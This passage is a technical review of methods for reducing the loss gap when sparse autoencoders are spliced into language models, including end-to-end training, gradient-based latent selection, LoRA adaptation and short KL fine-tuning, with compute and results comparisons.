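Tests of the latents give mixed results. In automated interpretability tests by Braun and colleagues, downstream latents scored about the same as ordinary ones at similar L0. At a similar loss gap, they scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, but no better at layer 10. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs did noticeably worse than others with similar loss on several tests in SAEBench, a suite of SAE evaluations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found two of those tests unreliable because noise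 dominated their scores in a comparison of closely related SAEs. A third, RAVEL, carried a small real signal. It tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, while leaving related facts intact.

Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who helped introduce end-to-end SAEs, later found a version of the problem in transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP blocks of a 67-million-parameter language model with transcoders. Transcoders trained on the model's output overfitted to that objective and did worse when the test conditions differed from it. Their latents also fired on less coherent sets of passages than the components found by the paper's new method, while the passages for transcoders trained layer by layer were about as coherent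 as those for the components.

The new method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. For each token, it marks a few pieces as necessary. During training, the output must stay close to the original model's when any combination of the other pieces is switched off, wholly or partly, including combinations that an optimiser has chosen to disrupt the output most. Because the pieces come from the model's own weights, there are fewer ways for them to produce the same output through a different computation.

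The protection weakens when the search for a harmful combination runs longer. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and over 25 after 160. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model using only the pieces marked as necessary, it performed like one trained with 8% to 12% of the original compute. That is about the same as the figure for OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, which covered only one layer rather than the whole model.

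### Why estimates of the cost differ

Braun and colleagues say that end-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training. At layer 6, on a single Nvidia A100 processor, an ordinary SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes to train and an end-to-end SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes, 2.4 times as long. The ratio was 3.3 at layer 2 and 1.9 at layer 10. Ordinary training runs the model only up to the SAE's layer, so it saves the most time when that layer is early. Matching the later activations added less than ten minutes at any layer.

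Karvonen gives a much higher figure of up to 48 times, but it covers only the compute for running the language model and assumes that six SAEs could have shared the activations. It is the product of three factors:

- **4** for the passes through the model. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which counts double.
- **2** for the layers after the SAE. To collect activations from the middle of a model, ordinary training can stop halfway.
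- **6** for sharing. Six ordinary SAEs can train on the same activations, whereas each end-to-end SAE needs its own passes through the model.

Ordinary training therefore uses half a forward pass per token for all six SAEs, while end-to-end training uses 6 × 4 = 24, or 48 times as much. That factor is an upper limit, because the second forward pass can start at the spliced layer, the backward pass can stop there, and freezing the model's weights roughly halves the arithmetic in the backward pass. With those savings, each SAE needs about two forward passes' worth of compute instead of four, which reduces the factor to 24. Training all six at once and sharing the original model's forward pass would reduce it to about 14.

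Neither 48 nor 24 includes updating the SAEs, which takes the same compute under either method. The earlier estimates for Gemma 2 2B show how much this matters. These are the totals for training six SAEs at the middle layer, using Karvonen's count of four passes:

| Dictionary width | Ordinary (billion operations per token) | End-to-end (billion operations per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5.3 | 128 | 24 |
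| 65,536 | 13.5 | 136 | 10 |
| 262,144 | 46 | 168 | 3.7 |
| 1,048,576 | 177 | 299 | 1.7 |

For wide dictionaries, updating the SAEs takes so much compute that the extra passes through the model matter less.

The same arithmetic explains the lower figure from Braun and colleagues. They timed one SAE at a time, so they shared no computation between SAEs, and their SAE was large relative to the model (71 million parameters, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small). By the usual rule of thumb, end-to-end training at layer 6 should take 2.0 to 2.8 times as much compute as ordinary training, depending on how efficiently it handles the passes. The measured ratio of 2.4 is in that range.

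End-to-end training also prevents researchers from shuffling activations from many texts into each batch, because the later layers need whole passages in order. Karvonen suspects that this contributed to the lower SAEBench scores. Training a large collection of SAEs this way would also lose most of the benefit of storing activations. Because of these drawbacks, researchers have developed alternatives that need less compute, such as adapting the language model to a fixed SAE or using the output loss only in a short final stage of training.

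### Using gradients to choose latents

Another option is to keep reconstruction error as the loss but use the model's output to decide which latents are active. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) do this with the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how quickly that loss changes as the activation moves in each direction. They found only a weak correlation between the size of a random change to an activation and its effect on the model's loss. Changes of the same size could differ in effect by up to a factor of a thousand, depending on their direction. The gradient predicted the effect much better, especially for small changes.

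Their gradient SAE modifies TopK. If zᵢ is the encoder's value for latent i, dᵢ is its direction and g is the gradient, the SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores:

scoreᵢ = zᵢ × (1 + w|dᵢ · g|)

The setting w determines how much the gradient affects a latent's score. The score affects only which latents the SAE keeps, and their strengths stay at zᵢ. Olmo and colleagues set w to 100,000. The gradient term |dᵢ · g| averaged only about 0.000025, so a typical latent's score was about 3.5 times zᵢ. For example, a latent with a strength of 1.0 and a gradient term of 0.000005 scores 1.5, while one with a strength of 0.6 and a gradient term of 0.00004 scores 3.0. The weaker latent ranks higher because the model is more sensitive to its direction.

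On layer 7 of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs increased the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, with similar reconstruction error. With 32 active latents, 34% of gradient SAE latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. When Olmo and colleagues added the latents' directions to activations, gradient latents raised the probability of the tokens they pointed towards by more than five times as much on average as TopK latents did. The strongest latents of both kinds had similar effects, so the difference came mainly from gradient SAEs having fewer latents that did almost nothing.

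Three human raters found the gradient latents about as interpretable as TopK latents, and the end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable. In practice, training took about as long as it did for TopK, despite the extra backward pass.

Gradient SAEs have their own drawbacks. The gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it may mislead where small changes have little effect on the model's output but larger ones matter. Encoding new text also requires a backward pass through the model. The gradient depends on which token actually came next, so the encoder receives some information about that token. Taking the absolute value limits this information by removing whether moving in a direction would make the token more or less likely. The experiments also used only about 14 million training tokens.

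Later work has used gradients in other ways. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) uses them to identify the latents that influence a model's output. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu et al., 2026) uses them to choose a layer for each token. It scores each candidate layer by multiplying the activation by the gradient there, then splices the SAE in at the highest-scoring layer. A single TopK SAE trains on the chosen activations from all the layers.

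On the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, splicing in this SAE with 64 active latents reduced the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the SAE filtering out parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But their method uses the true next token to choose the layer, at test time as well as in training. Although the activation itself comes only from the preceding text, as they point out, the choice of layer still carries information about the next token. A model predicting unseen text would not have that information, so the 0.20-nat reduction can't be compared with an ordinary loss gap.

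## Fine-tuning the model around a fixed autoencoder

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) keeps a trained SAE fixed and fine-tunes the language model to predict better while it runs on the SAE's reconstructions. On Gemma 2 models, fine-tuning on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap. End-to-end training and gradient SAEs, by contrast, change the autoencoder and leave the language model as it is.

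### The procedure

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has N rows and N columns, then B has N rows and r columns, and A has r rows and N columns, where r is called the rank. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a W with 2,304 rows and columns has 5.3 million entries. At rank 16, A and B together have 73,728, or 1.4% as many. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

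Adapting a model to an SAE then takes these steps:

1. Splice a trained SAE into its layer and freeze it.
2. Freeze the language model's own weights and attach a pair of LoRA matrices to each weight matrix in the layers to adapt.
3. As in end-to-end training, run a passage through both the original model and the spliced one, here with the adapters in place.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities and adjust only the LoRA matrices to reduce it.

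The adapted model is trained to match the original model's predictions rather than the actual next token in the text. Training on the actual next token could also reduce the loss by teaching the model more about the training text, which would make the SAE look better without repairing any of the damage it causes. The KL target largely avoids this because it penalises the adapted model for differing from the original, even when the adapted model predicts better.

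The procedure leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the adapters and the SAE restores the original model exactly, so a researcher can keep one copy of the model and attach a different set of adapters for each SAE.

### Which layers the adapters can change

When using a JumpReLU SAE, Chen and colleagues adapt only the layers after it. Adapters in earlier layers would change the activations that reach the SAE, which could increase the number of active latents. Karvonen, who later retested the method, describes this as a way for the adapters to "cheat".

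The three-entry activation from the earlier worked example shows how an adapter could lower the KL divergence by making the SAE less sparse. With a threshold of 1.05, the JumpReLU encoder activates two latents, d₁ and d₅. If an adapter doubled the activation to (4, −1, 2), the encoder's six values would double too, and d₃ and d₄ would also pass the threshold, making four active latents. Doubling the residual stream does little harm to the model, since later layers rescale it before using it. A trained dictionary can usually reconstruct better with more latents, so the KL divergence would fall. The KL loss has no term that penalizes the extra active latents, and adding one is difficult for the same reason that JumpReLU thresholds are hard to train.

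A TopK SAE with k = 2 would still keep only d₁ and d₅, however much the activation grew. Adapters can therefore go in every layer of a model with a TopK SAE without affecting L0.

Adapting every layer also lets the adapters before the SAE rearrange the activation so that the important content falls on directions the SAE reconstructs well. This matters because the SAE's reconstruction replaces the whole residual stream at the spliced layer for every token, leaving later layers with no other source of information about the text. Adapters after the SAE can only use the remaining latents to estimate what the SAE dropped. Karvonen's results fit this account. With a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, rank-16 adapters in all layers did almost as well as fine-tuning the SAE itself, while adapters placed only after the SAE did much worse.

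The drawback of placing adapters before the SAE is that they may slightly change what its latents mean. A latent may be active on different text, so its label needs checking again. When the adapters come only after the SAE, the SAE receives exactly the same activations as in the original model. Each latent is therefore active on the same tokens at the same strength, and any existing labels remain as accurate as they were.

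### Results on Gemma 2

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope SAEs for the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They varied the SAE's sparsity and width, the layer, the size of the language model and the rank of the adapters. Across these settings, the method closed between 30% and 55% of the loss gap.

Because this range is narrow, SAEs that start with much larger loss gaps gain more nats. If one SAE has twice the loss gap of another, it gains at least 30% of its own gap, or 60% of the smaller one, while the other SAE gains at most 55% of the smaller gap. At a given layer, the SAEs with the larger gaps are those with few active latents or narrow dictionaries.

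Depth has a more direct effect on JumpReLU SAEs, because inserting the SAE later leaves fewer layers to adapt. An SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B has about half the model's layers after it, while one near the end has only a few. The method still worked on a language model more than ten times as large as the smallest one.

Converting the loss to training compute shows how much closing half the gap helps. In the earlier illustration, a gap of 0.2 nats made a model perform like one trained with about 15% of its compute on one scaling curve and 3% on another. Closing half of that gap would raise these figures to 38% and 15%. This is a substantial improvement, but it is still equivalent to losing more than half of the training compute.

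### Training time compared with end-to-end SAEs

On Gemma 2 2B, Chen and colleagues reached a loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours to reach the same loss. This 20-fold speedup is the largest they report. Depending on the target loss, their method was 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma 2 2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B.

The end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss on Llama-3.2-1B than fine-tuning the model around a fixed SAE. This may be because an end-to-end SAE can learn to keep different information, while a fixed SAE has a dictionary chosen for reconstruction error, and the language model has to adapt to it. On Gemma 2 2B, the end-to-end SAE did not overtake fine-tuning in the time Chen and colleagues allowed. Fine-tuning is faster, but it may not give the lowest final loss for someone with a large budget and a small model.

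Chen and colleagues also say that their method needs 130 times fewer backward passes through the language model. They get this figure by dividing 2 billion tokens of end-to-end training by 15 million tokens of adaptation, which gives 133. The ratio compares the amounts of text used, not the amounts each method needs to reach the same loss. Braun and colleagues used about 410 million tokens to train their end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 small, which would reduce the ratio to about 27.

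Counting backward passes also leaves out most of the work of training the original SAE, which needs no backward pass through the language model but can take far longer than the adaptation. The ratio is therefore more relevant to someone who downloads a finished SAE than to someone who has to train one. The timed comparison is the better guide to what a researcher would gain in practice.

### The claim of a ten-million-fold speed-up

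Another way to fit a language model to its SAEs is to train the two together from the beginning. *sae regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such experiments on models less capable than GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues estimate that adapting a finished model is 10 million times faster than training one from scratch.

They divide 6 trillion tokens of pretraining by 15 million tokens of adaptation, which gives 400,000. They then divide by 0.03, because the adapters contain about 3% as many parameters as the model, and get 13 million. Adapters of that size have a rank of about 64 on every attention and MLP matrix in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, for a total of about 83 million trainable values.

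The figure for pretraining tokens is too high. Gemma 2 2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), so the token ratio is 133,000 to 1.

Dividing by 0.03 is a larger mistake, because training 3% of the parameters doesn't take 3% of the compute. For one N × N matrix, full training takes about N² multiplications on the forward pass, another N² to carry the gradient back to the matrix's input, and a third N² to compute the gradient for the matrix itself. LoRA avoids only the third, because computing the adapters' gradients still requires running both passes through the frozen matrices. Thinking Machines puts LoRA's total at 2N² + 6Nr, which is slightly more than two thirds of 3N² when the adapter rank r is small.

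The KL target adds a run of the original model. When the adapters come only after an SAE in the middle of the model, the two runs can share the first half, and the backward pass can stop at the SAE. The compute per token then comes to about 70% of that for ordinary training. These are the resulting ratios for Gemma 2 2B with a dictionary of 16,384 latents:

| What the comparison counts | Speed-up over pretraining |
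|---|---|
| The original estimate: 6 trillion tokens, with compute proportional to trainable parameters | 13 million |
| 6 trillion tokens, tokens only | 400,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens, tokens only | 133,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens, compute for the adaptation | about 200,000 |
| The same, plus updating the SAE on 4 billion tokens | about 16,000 |
| The same, plus collecting the SAE's activations | about 2,500 |

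The last two rows use the earlier estimates for Gemma Scope and are a fairer comparison with joint training, which produces the SAEs as well as the model. However, Google trained Gemma 2 2B to match the predictions of a larger model, and counting the compute to run that model would raise the ratios in the last three rows.

Even at the low end, adapting a model instead of pretraining a new one saves a great deal of compute. The adaptation itself takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a tenth of the number needed to update the 16,384-latent SAE. For an SAE with a million latents, the proportion would be well under a thousandth. Anyone with enough compute to train an SAE can therefore also adapt the model to it.

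### Splicing in several autoencoders at once

Following a computation through a model requires latents at several layers. If researchers splice in an SAE at each of them, the errors compound, because each later SAE reconstructs activations that earlier ones have already altered. *sae regularization produces more interpretable models* proposes measuring the combined effect as the rise in cross-entropy loss when reconstructions replace the activations at every layer.

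The worked example shows how a small error can grow. Suppose an earlier SAE changes the activation from (2, −0.5, 1) to (2, −0.5, 0.9), a squared error of 0.01. The encoder's value for d₅ drops from 1.1 to 1.02, below the threshold of 1.05, so the latent switches off and the reconstruction becomes (2, 0, 0). Its squared distance from the original activation is 1.25, compared with 0.04 if the earlier SAE had made no error. The next SAE would receive an activation even further from its training data.

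Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. With three SAEs in place, adapting the model reduced its loss from 3.55 nats to 2.45. With seven, the loss fell from 7.83 nats to 2.78. A loss of 7.83 nats corresponds to choosing among about 2,500 equally likely tokens, so the unadapted model had lost almost all of its ability to predict text. Adaptation reduced that number to about 16.

Going from three SAEs to seven added 4.28 nats to the loss without adapters but only 0.33 with them. The paper's text also gives a loss of almost 10 nats for five SAEs without adapters, which doesn't fit this pattern because it is higher than the loss for seven. The loss may depend on which layers the SAEs occupy as well as how many there are, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, adapters help much more with several SAEs than with one.

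A likely reason is that adapters between two SAEs can correct the first one's error before it reaches the second. But these adapters come before the second SAE, so the problem with sparsity returns. With several JumpReLU SAEs, it is worth checking whether the later ones activate more latents after adaptation than before.

### Why compounding errors matter for tracing circuits

A circuit is the set of components that produces a particular behaviour, along with the connections between them. Researchers who trace circuits through SAE latents usually can't run the model on the reconstructions alone, so they add the reconstruction error x − x̂ back at each layer and treat it as an extra component called an error node. The model then gives its usual output, but some of the computation passes through the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Karvonen notes that error nodes are often among the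 most important contributors to the behaviour being studied. Shi and colleagues report that removing them from the residual stream severely disrupts the model.

The same difficulty affects transcoders. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, replacing every MLP output with a cross-layer transcoder's prediction preserves the model's top next-token choice on only about 50% of prompts. To trace a circuit on one prompt, researchers freeze the attention patterns and normalisation values from the original run and add error corrections at each layer. The replacement model then matches the original's activations exactly on that prompt, but only because the corrections supply whatever the transcoder missed.

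If adaptation made the errors small enough, researchers could leave the error nodes out and study a model that runs entirely on latents. The seven-SAE result is a step towards this, but Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a simple or accurate circuit. Any circuit found this way would be from the adapted model, so to learn about the original, researchers would need to check that the original uses the same latents in the same way, for example by making the same interventions in both models.

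### What the adapters change

When Chen and colleagues adapted only the layer immediately after the SAE, they got 88% of the improvement that came from adapting all the later layers. Most of the recoverable damage therefore seems to come from something simple that the next layer can correct. Karvonen reached the same conclusion after finding that several different corrections each reduced the loss, but that combining them reduced it little further.

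Adapting only one layer leaves fewer changes to examine, which helps interpretability. The compute savings are limited because the gradient of the KL divergence still has to pass back through all the later layers to reach the adapters.

Adaptation improves predictions on average, but not on every token. On 37% of tokens, the adapted model predicted worse than the unadapted model with the same SAE, whereas about half would get worse if adaptation only shifted predictions at random. A researcher studying a particular behaviour should measure the loss on text that shows it, since the average could improve while that behaviour gets harder to reproduce.

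End-to-end SAEs trained on KL divergence alone seemed to reproduce the original model's output through different computations, with larger errors at later layers. By contrast, adding the adapters brought the activations at later layers slightly closer to the original model's.

This is reassuring, but the activations moved only slightly towards the original while the loss gap shrank by 30% to 55%, so most of the error in the activations remained. The adapters may have corrected the few directions that matter most to the output, which would bring the adapted model closer to the original's computation. Or they may have changed how the later layers use the flawed activations, in which case the model would have learned a small new computation of its own. The average distance between the activations and the originals can't distinguish between these possibilities.

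Chen and colleagues also found that the adapted models largely kept their scores on general benchmarks, and reported gains on tests of the latents' usefulness, including steering. Given the benchmark scores, adaptation on 15 million tokens is unlikely to have destroyed any broad ability. The scores are weaker evidence about internal changes, because a model can reach the same correct answers by different means.

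Karvonen's main objection is that the method changes the model under study, which many interpretability researchers want to avoid, and complicates the setup. An explanation of the adapted model applies to the original only to the extent that the two compute things in the same way. The objection is weaker if people use the adapted model itself, because the latents and adapters are then part of the system that needs explaining.

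### Fine-tuning attention to be sparse

Adapting the model to its SAEs reduces the errors at each layer, but it doesn't simplify the connections between latents at different tokens. Those connections pass through attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, and dozens of heads can contribute to a single connection. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use far fewer paths through these heads.

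Their method adds a gate to each attention edge, the path by which a head can carry information from one token to another. A closed gate blocks the path, whereas ordinary attention gives even unimportant tokens a small weight. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss at a set target. The emphasis shifts towards closing gates when the loss is below the target and towards predicting well when it is above. Draye and colleagues also added a KL term to keep the predictions close to the original model's, which made training more stable.

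They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 small and used LoRA for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 nats of the targets. For GPT-2 small, on passages of 64 tokens, 0.22% of edges is fewer than ten active edges per head. Draye and colleagues then found circuits for specific tasks that needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges. With cross-layer transcoders, they could more easily identify which heads produced a given connection between latents.

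The loss of these models rises by 0.02 to 0.04 nats, but they run without an SAE, so the figures aren't comparable with the loss increase from splicing one in. The change is also much more extensive than adapting a single layer after an SAE, because it removes more than 99% of the paths between tokens. A model that keeps a similar loss under that restriction may have dropped redundant paths, or it may have moved their computation elsewhere. The smaller circuits are easier to read in both cases, but only in the first would they reliably show how the original model worked.

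## Finishing with a short fine-tune of the autoencoder

End-to-end training needs extra passes through the language model for every training token, and LoRA changes the model under study. Karvonen trains the SAE on reconstruction error as usual and adds KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens. This avoids most of the extra passes and leaves the language model unchanged. On the SAEs Karvonen tested, it closed 20% to 50% of the loss gap.

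### The recipe

1. Train the SAE on reconstruction error with shuffled activations, stopping 25 million tokens before the end of the budget. Budgets usually run from 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so the final stage is between 0.5% and 10% of the total.
2. Load the language model, freeze its weights, and feed it whole passages in order. Karvonen used passages of 1,024 tokens, one or two to a batch.
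3. As in end-to-end training, run each passage with and without the SAE to get the KL divergence. Combine it with the reconstruction error at the SAE's layer as described below.
4. Adjust the SAE's encoder and decoder. Start with a learning rate of 0.00005 and lower it in a straight line to zero by the last step.

At two passages per batch, 25 million tokens take about 12,200 steps. The fine-tune can also start from an SAE that someone else trained, as Karvonen did with several SAEs from the SAEBench collection, fine-tuning each for 15 million tokens.

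Reconstruction error stays in the fine-tuning loss because dropping it brings no benefit. On one Gemma SAE, fine-tuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same loss on held-out text but a much worse reconstruction error. Keeping the activation close to the original also makes the SAE less able to produce the right output through a different computation, as the plain end-to-end SAEs seemed to do.

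### Balancing the two terms

The reconstruction error and the KL divergence are on different scales. Karvonen saw them differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. A fixed weight that suits one SAE may therefore suit another badly, and Braun and colleagues had to use very different weights at different layers. Karvonen instead recalculates the weight for every batch:

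loss = ½ (MSE + α × KL), where α = MSE / (KL + 0.00000001)

MSE is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstructions, averaged over the batch. The tiny constant prevents division by zero.

Suppose a batch has an MSE of 60 and a KL divergence of 0.2 nats. Then α is 300, the weighted KL term is 300 × 0.2 = 60, and the loss is ½(60 + 60) = 60. With α still at 300, a change to the SAE that lowers the KL divergence to 0.19 but raises the MSE to 62 would reduce the loss to ½(62 + 57) = 59.5, so training moves in that direction. If the weight were 1, the same change would raise the loss, because the KL divergence would fall by only 0.01 nats while the MSE would rise by 2.

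Training has to treat α as a constant when it calculates the gradient, as McDougall and colleagues specify in their version of the method. Otherwise α × KL would reduce to the MSE, and the KL divergence would have no influence at all. With α held constant, the gradient is

½ MSE × (gradient of MSE / MSE + gradient of KL / KL)

A 1% fall in the KL divergence therefore counts as much as a 1% fall in the MSE, whatever their units. In the example, the KL divergence falls by 5% and the MSE rises by 3.3%, so the change is worth making.

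The combined loss therefore always equals the MSE, to within rounding. It can stay flat or even rise while the KL divergence falls, so anyone monitoring a run has to record the two terms separately.

### Keeping a ReLU SAE sparse

A TopK SAE needs no further adjustment, because k fixes the number of active latents. A ReLU SAE has an L1 penalty whose strength the researcher has already tuned against the MSE, and the factor of ½ keeps that balance. If the penalty contributed 15 in the example, the loss would be 60 + 15 both before fine-tuning and when it starts. Adding the weighted KL term without halving would give 120 + 15, so the penalty would count for half as much relative to the other terms, and more latents would probably become active.

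L0 still drifted somewhat, which Karvonen thinks may be due to the unshuffled text. To correct this, Karvonen multiplies the penalty after every step by 0.999 if L0 is below its target and by 1.001 otherwise. If L0 stays above its target for 100 steps, the penalty ends up about 10% stronger. Without some such control, a lower loss gap might only reflect more active latents.

### Results on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B

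Karvonen compared the short fine-tune with full end-to-end training on 500 million tokens. Both methods used the same text in the same order. The end-to-end SAEs used the combined loss throughout, while the fine-tuned SAEs switched to it for the last 5%.

| Language model | Dictionary width | Active latents | Short fine-tune compared with end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 16,000 | 80 | Slightly better |
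| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 40, 80 and 160 | As good or better |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 20 | Worse, and still improving when training stopped |

The failure at 20 active latents matters because very sparse SAEs have the largest loss gaps and could gain the most from end-to-end training. Karvonen suggests that these SAEs need more tokens or a different learning rate. The learning-rate schedule is a plausible cause. The paper's appendix lists a constant rate for this comparison, but in the main text Karvonen recommends lowering the rate to zero and calls this important for good results. Nobody has yet shown that the recommended schedule fixes the problem.

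The short fine-tune took about half as long as end-to-end training. This agrees with the earlier estimates for Gemma 2 2B, which suggest it should need 40% to 66% less compute at this width, depending on how efficiently the software runs the passes through the model. Karvonen's setup ran the whole language model even while training on reconstruction error alone, so stopping at the SAE's layer would save more, as would sharing activations between SAEs. Karvonen says the saving can easily exceed 90%, and the same estimates give 87% to 91% for six SAEs with 16,384 latents each.

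How much compute the final stage takes relative to ordinary training depends mainly on the dictionary width. On Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning an SAE with 16,384 latents on 25 million tokens takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. That is 15% of the compute for updating such an SAE on the 4 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used. For a million-latent SAE trained on 16 billion tokens, the share is about 0.2%. A laboratory that trains hundreds of narrow SAEs on stored activations would notice the extra compute, but someone training one wide SAE would not.

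### What the KL term rewards

The KL term rewards agreement with the original model, which is not quite the same as predicting the next token well. Zeng and colleagues spliced in an SAE that works on a different layer for each token, and this lowered the loss by 0.20 nats. The improvement did not depend on using the true next token to choose the layer, because choosing it with the model's own top prediction lowered the loss by 0.21 nats. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on reconstruction error plus KL divergence. This cut the KL divergence by 80% but raised the loss to 0.07 nats above the original model's.

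Fine-tuning removed the SAE's improvements along with its errors. For most SAEs this isn't a drawback, because splicing them in makes the model's predictions worse, so moving back towards the original model improves them.

Freezing the encoder has the advantage that existing labels for when a latent fires remain valid. Karvonen trains both the encoder and the decoder, which can change when a latent is active. In three of the four SAEs where Karvonen tracked the weights, the decoder changed more than the encoder, so training the decoder alone might keep much of the gain, though Karvonen did not test this.

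### Comparison with adapting the language model

Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with training LoRA adapters, using 25 million tokens for each method and a TopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents, 80 of them active. Fine-tuning the SAE worked much better than placing adapters only after it, but only slightly better than placing them in every layer. It was also slightly faster.

The narrow lead over adapters in every layer may not hold, because it comes from one SAE and the adapters used the SAE's learning rate. Tuning the rate for the adapters might erase or reverse the lead.

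Even if the two methods perform about equally well, fine-tuning the SAE is usually the better choice, because it leaves the original model unchanged and works with any kind of SAE.

### Whether the fixes correct the same error

Karvonen tried two smaller corrections as well, both applied to the SAE's output x̂ before it enters the next layer. The first adds a low-rank linear adjustment:

y = x̂ + UVx̂

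The first correction is linear and uses thin matrices U and V, like those in LoRA. The second uses a small two-layer network instead. Both start with no effect and are trained on the KL divergence while the SAE stays fixed. Each achieved roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE.

The fine-tune and the corrections seem to repair mostly the same errors. When Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE and then trained either correction on top, the loss barely improved. Suppose fine-tuning alone closes 0.08 nats of a 0.2-nat gap and the linear correction alone closes 0.05. If they repaired separate errors, together they would close 0.13 nats, but Karvonen's result suggests the total would stay close to 0.08. Karvonen reports that LoRA adapters on the language model don't add much either, though the detailed two-stage experiments cover only the two small corrections.

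Karvonen then put LoRA adapters on the SAE's own weights. At rank 2, they captured more than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. For an encoder or decoder matrix of 2,304 by 65,536 entries, a rank-2 adapter has 135,680 trainable values, or 0.09% of the matrix. An adapter this small on the decoder can only shift reconstructions within a single plane, by an amount that depends on the active latents, while one on the encoder can only adjust the latents' values according to two numbers computed from the activation. Karvonen infers that SAEs trained on reconstruction error share a simple, easily corrected source of error.

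The inference is reasonable, but the failure of the gains to add up supports it less than it seems to. Since x̂ = Dz + b, the linear correction gives

y = (I + UV)Dz + (I + UV)b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. This is just the output of a different decoder, with new directions and a new bias, and full fine-tuning can learn that decoder directly. A linear correction on top of a well-trained decoder therefore has almost nothing left to add, whatever the errors are like. The small network is a better test, because no decoder can reproduce everything it does.

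The methods might also share a limit without correcting the same error. If 80 latents don't contain a piece of information, no method that uses only those latents can recover it. Several quite different corrections could each recover most of the recoverable information and end at about the same loss.

The rank-2 result is better evidence because it shows directly that a very small change is enough for much of the gain. But it comes from one SAE and concerns only part of the damage. If fine-tuning closes 20% to 50% of the gap, half of that gain is 10% to 25% of the gap, and at least half of the gap remains even after full fine-tuning. A simple error can account for a useful part of the loss without being the main reason SAEs damage a model. This fits the finding by Engels and colleagues that no small component of the reconstruction error, as they divided it, causes most of the added loss.

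No one yet knows what the simple error might be. Shrinkage is an unlikely explanation, because the effect appears in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Gurnee's evidence that the errors are unusually harmful doesn't help much either, because it weakened when Lee and Heimersheim used a better baseline.

The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan describe is a more specific candidate. They removed this direction from the activations before training, then added it back exactly to the SAE's output. In the models where the direction dominates, this reduced the rise in loss by up to 44% without training on the model's output. On tokens with very large activations, ordinary SAEs for three of the models had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with it.

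Part of that benefit comes from the extra number that carries the dominant direction past the SAE. The dominant direction might explain part of the easily corrected error in other models, but probably not in Gemma 2 2B, where Karvonen found the rank-2 result, because it is one of the two models in which the direction matters least. A direct test would be to fine-tune SAEs trained with and without the dominant direction and see whether the gains overlap.

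### Gemma Scope 2

Google used a version of the short fine-tune for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. After training their JumpReLU SAEs on reconstruction error, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned "a select few" with this loss:

loss = (MSE + α × β × KL) / (1 + β)

The automatic weight α is the same as Karvonen's. A new setting, β, controls how much the KL divergence counts relative to the reconstruction error. At β = 1 the formula is Karvonen's, and at β = 0 it is ordinary training on reconstruction error. At β = 3, the KL divergence supplies three quarters of the loss. For the batch in the earlier example, that gives (60 + 300 × 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 60, so the total again matches the MSE. Researchers can therefore change β without retuning the sparsity penalty. McDougall and colleagues apply the same objective to transcoders.

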